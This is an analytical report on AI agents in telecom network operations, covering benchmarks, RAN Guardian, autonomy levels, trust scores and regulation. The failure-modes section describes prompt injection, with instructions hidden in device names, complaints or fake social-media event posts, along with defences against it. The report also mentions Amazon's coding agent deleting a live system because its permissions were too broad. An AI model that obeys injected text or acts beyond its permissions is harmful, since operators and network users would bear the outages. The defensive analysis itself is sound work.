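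General models have improved a lot since that study. In the GSMA's January 2026 data, GPT-5.2 solved 75% of the TeleLogs problems, Claude Opus 4.5 57% and Gemini 3 Flash 53%. Each model answered 100 problems, so each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. GPT-5.2's lead is therefore probably real, but the gap between the other two could easily be due to chance. Newer models have since replaced all three.

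Scores from different leaderboards are hard to compare. Middle East AI News reports a troubleshooting score of 80% for GPT-5 in late 2025, higher than its successor's in January. In *Questions about this leaderboard*, a user called htkong points out that GPT-5's scores on the same benchmarks differ considerably between two public leaderboards.

By September 2026, telecom operators' models held six of the top ten places in the GSMA's ranking, according to TelecomTV's *Telcos step up to the AI model challenge* (2026). AT&T's OTel 2.0, trained on more than 400 billion tokens (word fragments), ranked first. A GSMA representative said general models had "improved massively" but still did not perform well on telecom tasks. The GSMA has an interest in that conclusion because it promotes telecom-specific models, though the ranking is some evidence for it. TeleLogs' training and test problems are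 both public, so it is easy to train a model for this test, even by accident.

Preparing the data better also helps. Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, report that general models invent facts and reason inconsistently when given raw telemetry. Their software first sorts the telemetry into a standard form, then makes the model follow a fixed path of decisions and tie its explanation to the evidence. This improved accuracy and consistency on the TeleLogs and TelecomTS datasets.

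Writing a configuration was much harder than choosing a cause. On TeleYAML, which tests whether a model can turn a request in ordinary language into a structured configuration that carries it out, the best models scored under 30 in late 2025, according to the GSMA. This is the test closest to what an agent does when it changes a network. The scores are a year old and may be a poor guide to current models. The GSMA's 2026 suite on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, contains 16,866 questions from seven benchmarks, but it includes neither TeleYAML nor a comparable test.

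### A language model outside the fast loop

A language model is too slow to control a radio link directly. *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that avoids this problem. The agent performs link adaptation, which means choosing how much data to pack into each transmission.

The usual method looks up the expected error rate for the current signal quality and shifts its estimate a little after each success or failure. It can need dozens of transmissions to adjust. The agent splits the work between several components:

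- **Language model:** it runs in the cloud and turns an operator's instruction into three weights that add up to 1. For "Extreme reliability, BLER < 0.1%", the example in its prompt puts 0.8 on errors, 0.1 on speed and 0.1 on delay. (BLER is the share of data blocks that arrive with errors.)
- **Forecast:** a neural network at the base station uses the last 100 transmission intervals to predict errors over the next five.
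- **Memory:** a search retrieves the five most similar situations from the past.
- **Controller:** a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with the language model's weights in its reward, picks one of 28 settings. It can go at most two steps above the setting that the past situations suggest.
- **Fixed rules:** these can override the controller, for example by forcing a more cautious setting when errors exceed 0.1%.

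The controller and its supporting components took 1.2 to 2.8 milliseconds per decision, within the 10 milliseconds allowed. The team tested the agent in a laboratory with two commercial phones, running each scenario five times for five minutes each.

| Version | Download speed, ordinary data | Block errors, high-reliability service |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 308.4 Mbit/s | 0.059% |
| Full agent | 320.7 Mbit/s | 0.009% |
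| Agent without the forecast | 305.0 Mbit/s | 0.081% |
| Agent without the memory | 311.5 Mbit/s | 0.012% |

The agent was 4% faster than the usual method and made 85% fewer errors. Without the forecast it did worse than the usual method on both measures, so most of the benefit depends on the forecast. The test didn't include a version without the language model, such as one where an operator sets three weights by hand, so the results can't show whether the language model contributed anything.

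Radio conditions barely changed during the runs. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes the gain more impressive, because the usual method already works almost perfectly on a stable link. But stable conditions also make forecasting easier, and a phone on a train would be a much harder test of both methods. The usual method's average error rate was already below the 0.1% target for the high-reliability service, though its error rate often rose above the target for short periods.

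The design is still a sensible way to use a language model. If the model misread an instruction, it would produce poor weights, but the fixed rules and the limit on settings would partly contain the effects. The design also fits Rossi's division between the slow loop and the fast one.

### What deployed agents may do alone

Network operations still accounted for only 16% of telecom companies' generative AI deployments, according to figures from the GSMA's research arm in TelecomTV's *MWC26* (2026).

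The best-documented agent on a live mobile network is RAN Guardian, which Deutsche Telekom built with Google Cloud and launched in Germany in November 2025 to prepare its radio network for crowds. According to the launch announcement, three agents work in a cycle. The first searches public directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. The second checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic and monitors them during the event. The third makes changes such as moving capacity or adjusting settings, and records the results.

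*Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) gives the company's own figures for the RAN Guardian agent. In its first month, the agent triggered over 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets. During the 2026 carnival season, it identified about 130 events with more than 10,000 expected visitors each. Of the 611 mobile sites serving these events, only five reached peak load, and the agent adjusted them.

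The company also reports that the time to manage a major event fell from hours to about a minute. Its launch announcement, by Geelen, had said it fell from roughly an hour to a few minutes, so the starting point is uncertain, but either version is a large reduction. The figures don't show how the five sites would have performed without the changes, or how often an adjustment made matters worse. Even if the first 100 actions had all gone well, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the statistical rule of three.

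At an industry forum in 2025, Deutsche Telekom's Ahmed Hafez said the agent chooses from a finite list of actions that the company considers safe. TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025) reports that the agent logs each action and its result, and that staff review the actions and can stop the agent at any point. The agent needs no prior approval for most actions.

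A short list of permitted commands is a strong safeguard because a model that makes an error can't issue a command outside it. But two permitted adjustments that are harmless alone can still undo each other at neighbouring sites, as the handover and load-balancing functions did.

Deutsche Telekom has since developed a broader system, MINDR, to trace service problems across the radio, transport and core domains. In February 2026 the company planned to make the first production releases later that year. In October, Tomás (2026) reported in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the operator would keep human approval for critical changes. This makes sense because a mistake in the core can affect far more people than one at a carnival site.

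Most other documented systems leave changes to people or to existing control software. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, an August survey led from Nokia Bell Labs, compare many of them:

| System | Status | What it does alone | Who or what controls changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAN Guardian | Live in Germany | Finds events, checks capacity, carries out listed actions | The agent, within its list; staff monitor it |
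| NetAssistant | In use in data centres | Turns an engineer's question into a ready-made diagnostic procedure and runs it | Engineers |
| BiAn | In use at Alibaba Cloud | Ranks the devices most likely to have caused a failure and explains why | Engineers |
| Confucius | In use for two years, with over 60 applications | Plans and runs procedures made of approved steps | Verification and validation before any step that may change the network |
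| OSS-GPT | Experimental | Plans requests to operators' support systems | A person, for anything that creates, changes or deletes a service |

Huawei's project with the Indonesian operator IOH uses a digital twin to validate the agents' actions, whereas Deutsche Telekom limits the possible actions in advance. Using a twin can allow a wider range of changes, but their safety depends on how well the twin predicts their effects.

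### How agents go wrong

Language models sometimes invent facts. The GSMA's *Addressing the AI Accuracy Gap* describes models that made up radio frequency bands and suggested repairs that would have increased packet loss. Its examples come from the GPT-4 period, and newer models make such mistakes less often. Software can also catch an invented parameter in a command fairly easily by checking it against the list of parameters the equipment accepts.

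A real parameter with a bad value is harder to catch. A command that sets a handover offset to −24 dB passes a format check because the standard allows that value. Software can enforce the narrower limit that is safe in practice only after someone has specified it.

Plausible wrong causes are even harder to catch, because a fluent explanation gives an engineer little reason to look further. Asking the model to explain its steps doesn't solve this. Ericsson warns that such explanations have the same reliability problems as the answers. An explanation calculated from recorded behaviour is better evidence. Before Ericsson moved a reinforcement-learning controller for energy saving from a simulator to a customer's live network, engineers calculated which inputs most affected its choices. After the move, they used software that summarises the controller's past actions in sentences, for example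 that it switches an antenna on when throughput on a certain frequency layer is low.

An agent can also give different answers for the same fault. Language models normally generate text partly at random, and a small change in the wording of a request can change the result. On TeleLogs, Qwen3 scored 33.8% on single attempts and 37.0% when the most frequent of four answers was used. The two scores would be equal if it always gave the same answer. Voting in this way removes some random errors but not the ones a model makes every time. Engineers who rerun an agent after an incident may also be unable to reproduce what it did.

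False or outdated telemetry misleads an agent much as it misleads older models. Yesterday's network map may still show a link that failed this morning, and Zhang and colleagues note that records from different domains often have different timestamps and names for the same thing. An agent that combines these records can produce a convincing but outdated description of the network.

Unlike counters and measurements, text exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which a language model follows an instruction hidden in its data. This can happen because the model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text. An attacker might hide an instruction to ignore alarms from a certain site in a device's name or a customer's complaint. According to Ericsson, the only sure way to prevent this would be to separate instructions from data completely, which the design of language models makes impossible.

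RAN Guardian reads social media, where anyone can post. Someone could announce a fake parade, and an attacker could hide instructions to the agent in the announcement. Deutsche Telekom has the agent verify what it finds, and the list of permitted actions limits the harm. A fake parade would most likely give a few sites capacity they don't need and leave less for others.

### Twenty steps at 98%

Small error rates add up when an agent takes many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, then

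chance that all *n* steps succeed = *p*ⁿ

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

An agent that is right 98% of the time at each step completes a 20-step repair without error only 67% of the time. Raising that to 98% requires 99.9% reliability at each step.

Checking an agent's work at each step makes it much more likely to complete a task. If software tests the outcome of each step and corrects nine in ten mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises to 96%. Early checks help because later steps build on the first diagnosis.

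Errors are usually not independent. If an agent failed at every step on 2% of faults and never on the others, each step would be 98% reliable on average, and 98% of repairs would succeed. Real agents probably fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. When errors cluster, fewer repairs go wrong, but those that do may contain many bad commands in a row. Ericsson also warns that an error can pass from one agent to another, or stay in an agent's memory and affect later jobs.

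*TeleResilienceBench* (2026) gives a model half of a reasoning trace on a telecom problem and asks it to finish. In one TeleLogs example, the trace breaks off while it is still unclear how to read the data. A more resilient model would start the analysis again rather than build on that confusion. For an operator, this kind of test is a better guide to how a model will handle long repairs than a score for answering from a clean start.

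### Limits on what an agent can reach

Both the Ericsson white paper and the August survey assume that agents will make mistakes, and they place most of the protection outside the language model. Ericsson recommends limiting what an agent can do and for how long. An agent investigating cell 919 needs to read measurements from that area and perhaps change one offset for an hour, so it doesn't need a tool that can send any command to any device. Amazon's coding agent had broader permissions than its engineer expected when it deleted a live system in December 2025.

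Agents are attractive partly because they can handle jobs nobody planned for. Narrow permissions remove some of that flexibility, because every new kind of repair needs a new tool or a wider permission.

Ericsson suggests several layers of defence against prompt injection, including filters on incoming text and separate models for trusted and untrusted material. In an event-planning agent, for example, one model with no access to tools could read social media and pass on only a date, a place and an expected number of visitors. A second model would then plan network capacity without seeing the original text. This would stop hidden commands from reaching the second model, although a false attendance figure could still get through.

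Retrieval reduces the number of facts a model invents. Before the model answers, software looks up relevant documents, settings and past incidents and adds them to the prompt. Ericsson recommends storing the network's actual configuration in a structured knowledge base, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Models get less accurate as the prompt gets longer, so the software can't simply add everything. The knowledge base also has to be current, and Zhang and colleagues propose that the system track how long each piece of information remains valid.

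### Proposals, validation and approval

Zhang and colleagues separate writing a proposal from having the authority to apply it. The language model may gather evidence and draft a change, while existing software and people decide whether the change reaches the network. The survey derives four requirements for operators:

- Keep the drafting of changes separate from the authority to apply them.
- Write each proposal in a form that software can check against the operator's rules and the equipment's formats.
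- Apply changes under control, monitor them and be able to recover.
- Record the request, the evidence, the checks, the actions and the result.

The system should also fail safely if telemetry is missing, a tool is unavailable or the request is ambiguous.

For the offset between cells 919 and 737, a proposal that meets these requirements might look like this:

| Part of the proposal | Content |
|---|---|
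| Evidence | Measurements from both cells, with their times |
| Change | Lower the pair's offset from 0 to −2 dB |
| Scope | This pair only |
| Assumptions | Cell 737 has spare capacity; cell 919 is working normally |
| Expected result | Fewer phones with slow downloads near the border |
| Reason to undo it | Dropped calls or ping-pong handovers increase |

The second assumption matters most here. Software could test it by comparing cell 919's speeds with those of similar cells. If the comparison showed that the cell was broken, the software would stop the proposal before the change hid the fault. Verification and digital twins can then check the change itself. If a check fails, the proposal goes back to the agent with the reason for the failure.

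Human approval is the last check, and it works only if the person has time to review the action. Ericsson notes that it isn't practical where a system acts faster than people can react. For those systems, it recommends fixed program code that checks and limits the agent's actions. This code should not use a language model, because text that caused the agent to err might cause the checker to err too.

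Approval can also become a formality. Suppose an engineer receives 200 proposals a day and 98% of them are right. An engineer who approved them all without reading would let through four mistakes a day, but would usually appear to be doing the job well. The operator can help prevent this by requiring approval only for changes that are hard to reverse or affect shared equipment, and by occasionally inserting a proposal with a known error to check whether engineers catch it.

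### Wider autonomy or advisers only

The main arguments for giving agents more authority are speed and volume. By February, RAN Guardian had identified 237,000 events for 2026, far more than a team could prepare for by hand. If an engineer takes 20 minutes to approve a change that the agent prepares in one minute, nearly all the delay comes from the approval. People are also an imperfect safeguard, as the skipped review at AT&T showed.

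Agents that only give advice would still bring much of the benefit when diagnosis takes most of the time. At Rogers, finding the cause took 14 hours. An agent that put the deleted filter near the top of a list of possible causes could have saved much of that time without permission to change anything, provided it could still reach the routers.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence doesn't yet justify giving agents direct, end-to-end authority over live networks. Production experience is strongest for agents that diagnose faults or run approved procedures. Most benchmarks test only diagnosis, so a high score on TeleLogs, for example, is no evidence that an agent can safely carry out the repair. They ask researchers to state exactly which part of the work a test covers and what the agent may do without approval.

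This objection is convincing for backbone routes and core software, where one bad command can cut off millions of people. It is weaker for actions like RAN Guardian's. Adjusting one site during a parade affects a limited area, staff can reverse it, and leaving the site alone may overload the cell. Deutsche Telekom treats the two cases differently, using a fixed list for small actions and requiring human approval for critical ones, though the success of this approach depends on which changes the company counts as critical.

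Operators can collect better evidence before they extend an agent's authority. Zhang and colleagues suggest replaying past incidents, injecting faults into a test network, and running the agent in "shadow mode", where it proposes actions during live operations but can't carry them out. Engineers can then compare its proposals with what they did. Shadow mode exposes bad diagnoses safely, but like recorded data, it can't show the effect of changes that nobody made.

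Evidence of an agent's reliability also goes out of date when its underlying model is updated. At 100 actions a month, an agent would need two and a half years to complete the 3,000 faultless actions that the rule of three requires to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Deutsche Telekom announced RAN Guardian in February 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.0 and launched it nine months later with Gemini 2.5. Zhang and colleagues recommend that operators repeat the tests after such an update and reduce the agent's authority if it does worse.

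## Moving from pilots to whole networks under standards and law

When the TM Forum published its levels in 2019, L4 was a distant goal, but operators soon set target dates for it. According to Huawei's *Striding Towards the Intelligent World* (2023), 14 leading operators, including Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, had made autonomous networks part of their group strategies and aimed to reach L4 between 2025 and 2027. Serberis (2024), in *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs*, also counted 14 operators but said they had announced plans to reach L4 by 2025 in *some* of their operations.

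That qualification made the target much easier to meet. According to TM Forum's *Validated Progress, Proven Value* (2025), operators were achieving the ambition that year. Yet the same release described China Mobile as "nearing" L4 in several domains, and China Telecom was aiming for L4 in 40% of its most valuable tasks by December.

TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) gives the latest count, from November. Twenty operators hold 53 L4 certificates, up from 15 certificates at six operators a year earlier, and 87% of them are in Asia. So even if all six early holders were among the 14 with a 2025 target, most of the 14 had no certificate by then. (An operator can reach a level without applying for one.)

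Each certificate covers one task in one part of the network. The TM Forum's assessment tool covered 17 such tasks in late 2025, according to TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics*, and the average holder has fewer than three certificates. Target dates for whole networks are now later. TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* reports that Telefónica aims for L4 in three of its four main markets by 2030.

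Surveys that rate operators as a whole, such as *Navigating autonomous networks* by the IBM Institute for Business Value and the TM Forum, find them less advanced. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* describes two more of these surveys, by the TM Forum and the consultancy Accenture. The figure from Bain's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks* covers only selected domains, so it is closer to what the certificates measure.

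| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| IBM Institute for Business Value | Average level of 1.9; 6% of operators report L4 |
| TM Forum, March 2026 | 21% of respondents put their company at L3 or above overall |
| Accenture | 79% of operators are at L0 or L1 |
| Bain | 20% of operators report L4 or L5 in selected domains |

The TM Forum's figure was 19% a year earlier. The forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies, which gives a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The forum also places most operators between L2 and L3, which is hard to reconcile with Accenture's result. The two may have surveyed different kinds of company or applied the levels differently.

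### How an assessor scores a level

TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Choose a task and a domain, such as fault management in the radio network.
2. Divide the work into intent handling, awareness, analysis, decision and execution, each with its own list of activities.
3. Answer a questionnaire on how far people or software carry out each activity.
4. Turn the answers into a score, such as 3.8.

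Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) describes NBN Co, an Australian operator that received a certificate in June 2026 for its fixed wireless network. Its software handles a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades the service. NBN Co got the top answer in all eight areas assessed, for a score of 4.0. If the score is a plain average, an operator with seven areas at 4 and one at 2 would get 3.75, even if the weak area was deciding when to reverse a bad change.

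At first operators filled in the questionnaire themselves. EANTC, an independent test laboratory that had co-signed the blueprint, wondered in its *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint* whether they would answer conservatively or with marketing in mind. The TM Forum added an audit in 2025, and only trained and certified evaluators may submit results for it, according to TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025). In March 2026 the TM Forum still considered its tool too subjective and was revising it. Executives at Blue Planet, which sells automation software, say that operators overstate their levels in public, according to Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026). Blue Planet gains if operators believe they have more left to automate, but the TM Forum's finding that its tool is too subjective is consistent with the executives' claim.

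Tests on live networks are a better source of evidence. In March 2026, the TM Forum and CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, agreed that CAICT would run such tests in China (TM Forum, 2026). In the first test of a core network, China Unicom scored 3.8 for fault management. The press release *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (PR Newswire, 2026) also reports that 98.3% of the software's diagnoses succeeded. At that rate, 170 of every 10,000 diagnoses would fail. The release doesn't define success, so the 98.3% may include completed diagnoses that named the wrong cause.

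### L4 without reliability

The levels include no error rate, but the blueprint has a separate formula for the damage from changes:

major faults from changes = (1 − share of major changes that succeed first time) × number of major changes

Suppose two operators each make 2,000 major changes a year. The operator at L4 succeeds 99% of the time and has 20 major faults, while the operator at L2 succeeds 99.9% of the time and has two.

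Certificates also leave out unusual cases, where failures may do the most harm. In December 2026 the Malaysian operator DNB announced L4 for three of five categories of radio fault. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* reports DNB's figure that these three account for 98% of daily incidents. That figure counts all incidents equally, whatever their size, so the Rogers outage of 2022 would count as one. NBN Co's software likewise works without people only in the "standard operational flow".

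The blueprint's own targets leave people plenty to do at L4:

| Task | Some of the L4 targets |
|---|---|
| Fault management | Software handles at least 90% of the types of case; people make site visits and review high-risk commands |
| Radio optimisation | Software closes over 60% of routine tickets; total optimisation time falls by 15% |
| Home broadband complaints | Software fixes 55% of common faults remotely; the average site visit takes under 15 minutes, down from over 45 |

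The research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer for exceptions, according to Telecoms Tech News.

### Claimed savings and reported savings

In its 2019 white paper, the TM Forum promised repairs in minutes at L3 and seconds at L4. A drop from ten minutes to ten seconds, for example, would be a 98% cut. China Mobile reports a 30% cut in average repair time from reaching L4 in its operations centres, and Telkomsel, an Indonesian operator, reports a 6% cut from a trial of predictive operations. Both are far short of the original promise, though the averages probably include repairs that need a technician on site, which software can't shorten much.

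China Mobile also reports that it has cut major faults by 80% and saved more than 3,200 person-years of labour and more than 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The TM Forum's release does not include the starting number of faults or the period for any of these figures, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from autonomy and how much from newer equipment.

The first certified L4 system is Ericsson software that saves energy in the radio network of the Danish operator TDC NET. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* reports that the software cut energy per gigabyte by roughly 5% in the part of the network it covered and saved an estimated 800 megawatt-hours in 2024. At an assumed price of €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the saving is worth €120,000 before subtracting the cost of the software. Energy per gigabyte also falls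 whenever traffic grows, because a base station uses a lot of power even when it is nearly idle, so a buyer should ask for a comparison with similar cells that don't run the software.

T-Mobile US made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many customers stayed connected because of them. The claim that software could resolve 95% of trouble tickets is some operators' estimate of what high automation might achieve. I would plan on savings closer to TDC NET's 5% or China Mobile's 30% than to these larger numbers, although none of the published figures comes from a controlled comparison.

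### What slows deployment

TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* gives more results from the survey of 125 people:

| Obstacle | Respondents who find it very challenging |
|---|---|
| Data quality | 61% |
| Automation across several domains | 60% |
| Data in separate silos | 45% |
| No clear path to L4 | 44% |
| Lack of skills in AI and autonomous networks | 36% |
| Immature technology | 33% |

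Most operators still run old systems in every domain, and each system needs its own connection to the new software. More than half of the respondents also said their software processes don't suit AI. Andrea Folgueiras, Telefónica's technology chief, said operators cannot be autonomous using a process built 10 years ago.

In 2024 EANTC tested routers and controllers from five manufacturers together. Software could already set up selected services automatically. Automatic troubleshooting needed more work because the equipment used several telemetry standards. EANTC called automatic optimisation experimental in most domains, since mistakes could do harm and AI was hard to predict in conditions it hadn't been trained for. Operators have certified some optimisation since then, but usually with one main vendor.

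About a third of respondents rated data security and regulation as very challenging. A company that can't move customer data between countries, or between an operator and its vendor, has to train its models on less data and may need a separate model for each place.

**Thousands of local models.** The TM Forum's summary of the survey has no figures on model upkeep, but a rough calculation shows how much work it could take. Suppose an operator keeps three models for each of 2,000 areas, and each of these 6,000 models raises one drift alarm a month. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to check each alarm, the checks take 2,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about 12 people. Without these checks, models may learn to treat a fault as normal traffic.

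Small forecasting models are cheap to run, but language models cost more because the operator pays for each investigation. In China Unicom's alarm trial, one city still had about 8,000 alarms a day after filtering. If an agent used 50,000 tokens to investigate each one, at an assumed $2 per million tokens, the bill would be $800 a day, or about $290,000 a year. Grouping related alarms first would cut the bill a great deal.

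Liability is unclear when several parties contribute to a failure. Suppose one vendor's model forecasts the load, another vendor's controller switches off a radio carrier under a policy that an engineer at the operator approved, and an emergency call then fails. Each party can blame the others. Contracts between the companies settle some of this. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim compensation under it, for injury, damaged property or lost data, so an operator can't use it to recover lost revenue from a vendor.

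Operators at a TM Forum event in 2025 named organisational inertia and fragmented data as the main barriers to wider automation. Some of that inertia is reasonable, because staff have to trust or override the software and remain responsible for a network whose decisions they can't always explain. Laurent Leboucher of Orange, who chairs the operators' alliance NGMN, says in Computer Weekly's *AI-driven operating model key to cloud-native, autonomous networks* that operators need a way to add autonomy "without sacrificing reliability or control".

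The savings make this harder. China Mobile reports over 30% less labour in back-office operations. If operators save labour by cutting jobs, fewer people will know the network well enough to take over. Recovery depended on people in all five of the large outages described earlier.

### The ITU's trust score

Autonomy levels don't measure trustworthiness, so a focus group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, designed a separate score. ITU's *Trustworthiness evaluation for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond* (2022) starts from five principles: accountability, equitability, explainability, robustness and safety. It turns them into six measurable qualities, each with several indicators. The person or body that authorises the network to act alone chooses the indicators and their weights:

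score for a quality = sum of (weight × indicator)

trust score = sum of (weight × score for each quality)

The weights in each set add up to 1 and are equal unless the operator has a reason to change them. The result can be a yes or no, a level or a percentage. An evaluator can test the software on the live network or on a digital twin, before authorisation and repeatedly afterwards.

The specification lists indicators for network optimisation, which includes load balancing between cell A at the railway station and its neighbour B. The percentages here are made up:

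| Quality | Indicators for the load balancer | Results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Same decision when the inputs are replayed; decision made in time | 98%, 100% | 99% |
| Stability | Time without interruption; maturity | 98%, 80% | 89% |
| Controllability | Decisions that staff could predict; time under supervision; steps that staff can take over | 90%, 100%, 80% | 90% |
| Resilience | Backups completed; correct fallbacks; ability to reset | 100%, 95%, 90% | 95% |
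| Interpretability | Steps that are visible, translatable into some language, and understandable | 60%, 60%, 30% | 50% |
| Adaptability | Ability to change its own process; requirements still met after a change | 80%, 70% | 75% |

With equal weights, the trust score is (99 + 89 + 90 + 95 + 50 + 75) / 6 = 83%.

For this task, "accuracy" measures only whether decisions are repeatable and prompt. A load balancer that consistently and promptly sent users to the wrong cell would still score 99%. The specification has an indicator for correct results, called precision, but omits it from the list for optimisation. Adding a poor precision score of 60% would lower accuracy to 86% and the trust score only to 81%.

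The formula for interruptions also divides the time interrupted by the total time, so more interruption wrongly raises the trust score. The table above reverses this formula. Without the correction, the load balancer would score 75% when interrupted 2% of the time and 79% when interrupted 50% of the time.

Averaging also hides serious weaknesses. If no fallback ever worked, resilience would be zero, but the trust score would still be 67%. The specification requires a network to satisfy all five principles as well as reach the required score, but it sets no minimum for any of them. Its accident indicator, used for other tasks, divides accidents by the total number of actions and decisions. One nationwide outage in a million decisions would barely change the result, unless the assessor also weighed the losses, as the guidance allows.

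The maturity indicator may be circular. The specification refers evaluators to existing standards for the maturity of autonomous systems. If evaluators measure maturity by autonomy level, giving software more control raises its trust score.

Operators can fix most of this because the specification lets them choose other indicators for each case. For the load balancer, I would add precision and accidents, weight accidents by the number of users affected, and set a minimum for each quality. The list of qualities is the most useful part of the document because operators who follow it have to test fallbacks and manual control as well as performance. The single percentage is much less useful, and the specification limits comparisons to systems tested on the same task under the same conditions.

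### ETSI's trust services

ETSI's ZSM 012, a specification on AI for "zero-touch" network management, treats trust as a service that management software can provide, with separate services for data and for models. The separation helps because faulty data and faulty models need different remedies. For the load balancer, a data service could check that cell B's load reports are recent, complete and from a known source, while a model service could check whether the forecasts still meet the operator's requirements. If the reports were false, the operator should exclude them, because retraining on them would make the forecasts worse. Someone would still have to set and test the limits for both services.

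### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a *safety component* in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk.

Whether a network controller counts as high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity. On this reading, a model that detects overheating in a core site could be high-risk, while a load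 balancer would not be.

However, the Act's definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people's health or safety. A controller that could cut off emergency calls by switching off the only cell in a valley might meet that test, but a vendor would need legal advice. Under the narrow reading, the law would oddly cover the fire alarm but not the software that can disconnect a region.

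For systems that are high-risk, Article 15 sets requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:

| Article 15 asks for | Evidence a vendor could offer for a network controller |
|---|---|
| An appropriate level of accuracy, stated in the instructions for use | Error rates on networks absent from the training data |
| Consistent performance throughout the system's life | Monitoring for drift, and new tests after retraining |
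| Resilience to errors and faults, including those from interaction with people or other systems | Joint tests with other controllers; a fallback that staff use regularly |
| Protection against harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Checks on whether the controller's own actions distort its training data |
| Measures against poisoned data, manipulated inputs and similar attacks | Records of where data came from; tests with false telemetry |

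The article fits quite well with the failures researchers have found in network models. But it requires an "appropriate" level without giving a number, so what counts as appropriate in practice will depend on technical standards and how regulators apply them.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for Annex III systems to **2 December 2027**. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian telecom regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Systems already on the market by then get a grace period, and the new law clarifies its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the 2024 text, the rules apply to such a system only after its design changes significantly. Routine retraining on new data may not count as a significant change, but replacing a forecasting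 model with an agent that issues commands probably would.

### China

Chinese law applies to telecom operators mainly through rules on infrastructure security. A 2021 regulation on critical information infrastructure covers public communications and requires operators to test security and assess risks at least once a year, whether or not they use AI. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover an agent that works only inside an operations centre. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, calls in general terms for AI risk assessment and supervision.

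A vendor that sells the same controller in both markets faces EU rules that depend mainly on the system's purpose and Chinese rules that focus on the infrastructure it runs in. China is ahead in one practical respect, because CAICT already measures autonomous functions on live networks. Its published result for China Unicom covers autonomy and successful diagnoses. The same kind of test could also record wrong actions, failed fallbacks and recovery times, which regulators in either market would need in order to judge whether a controller is safe.
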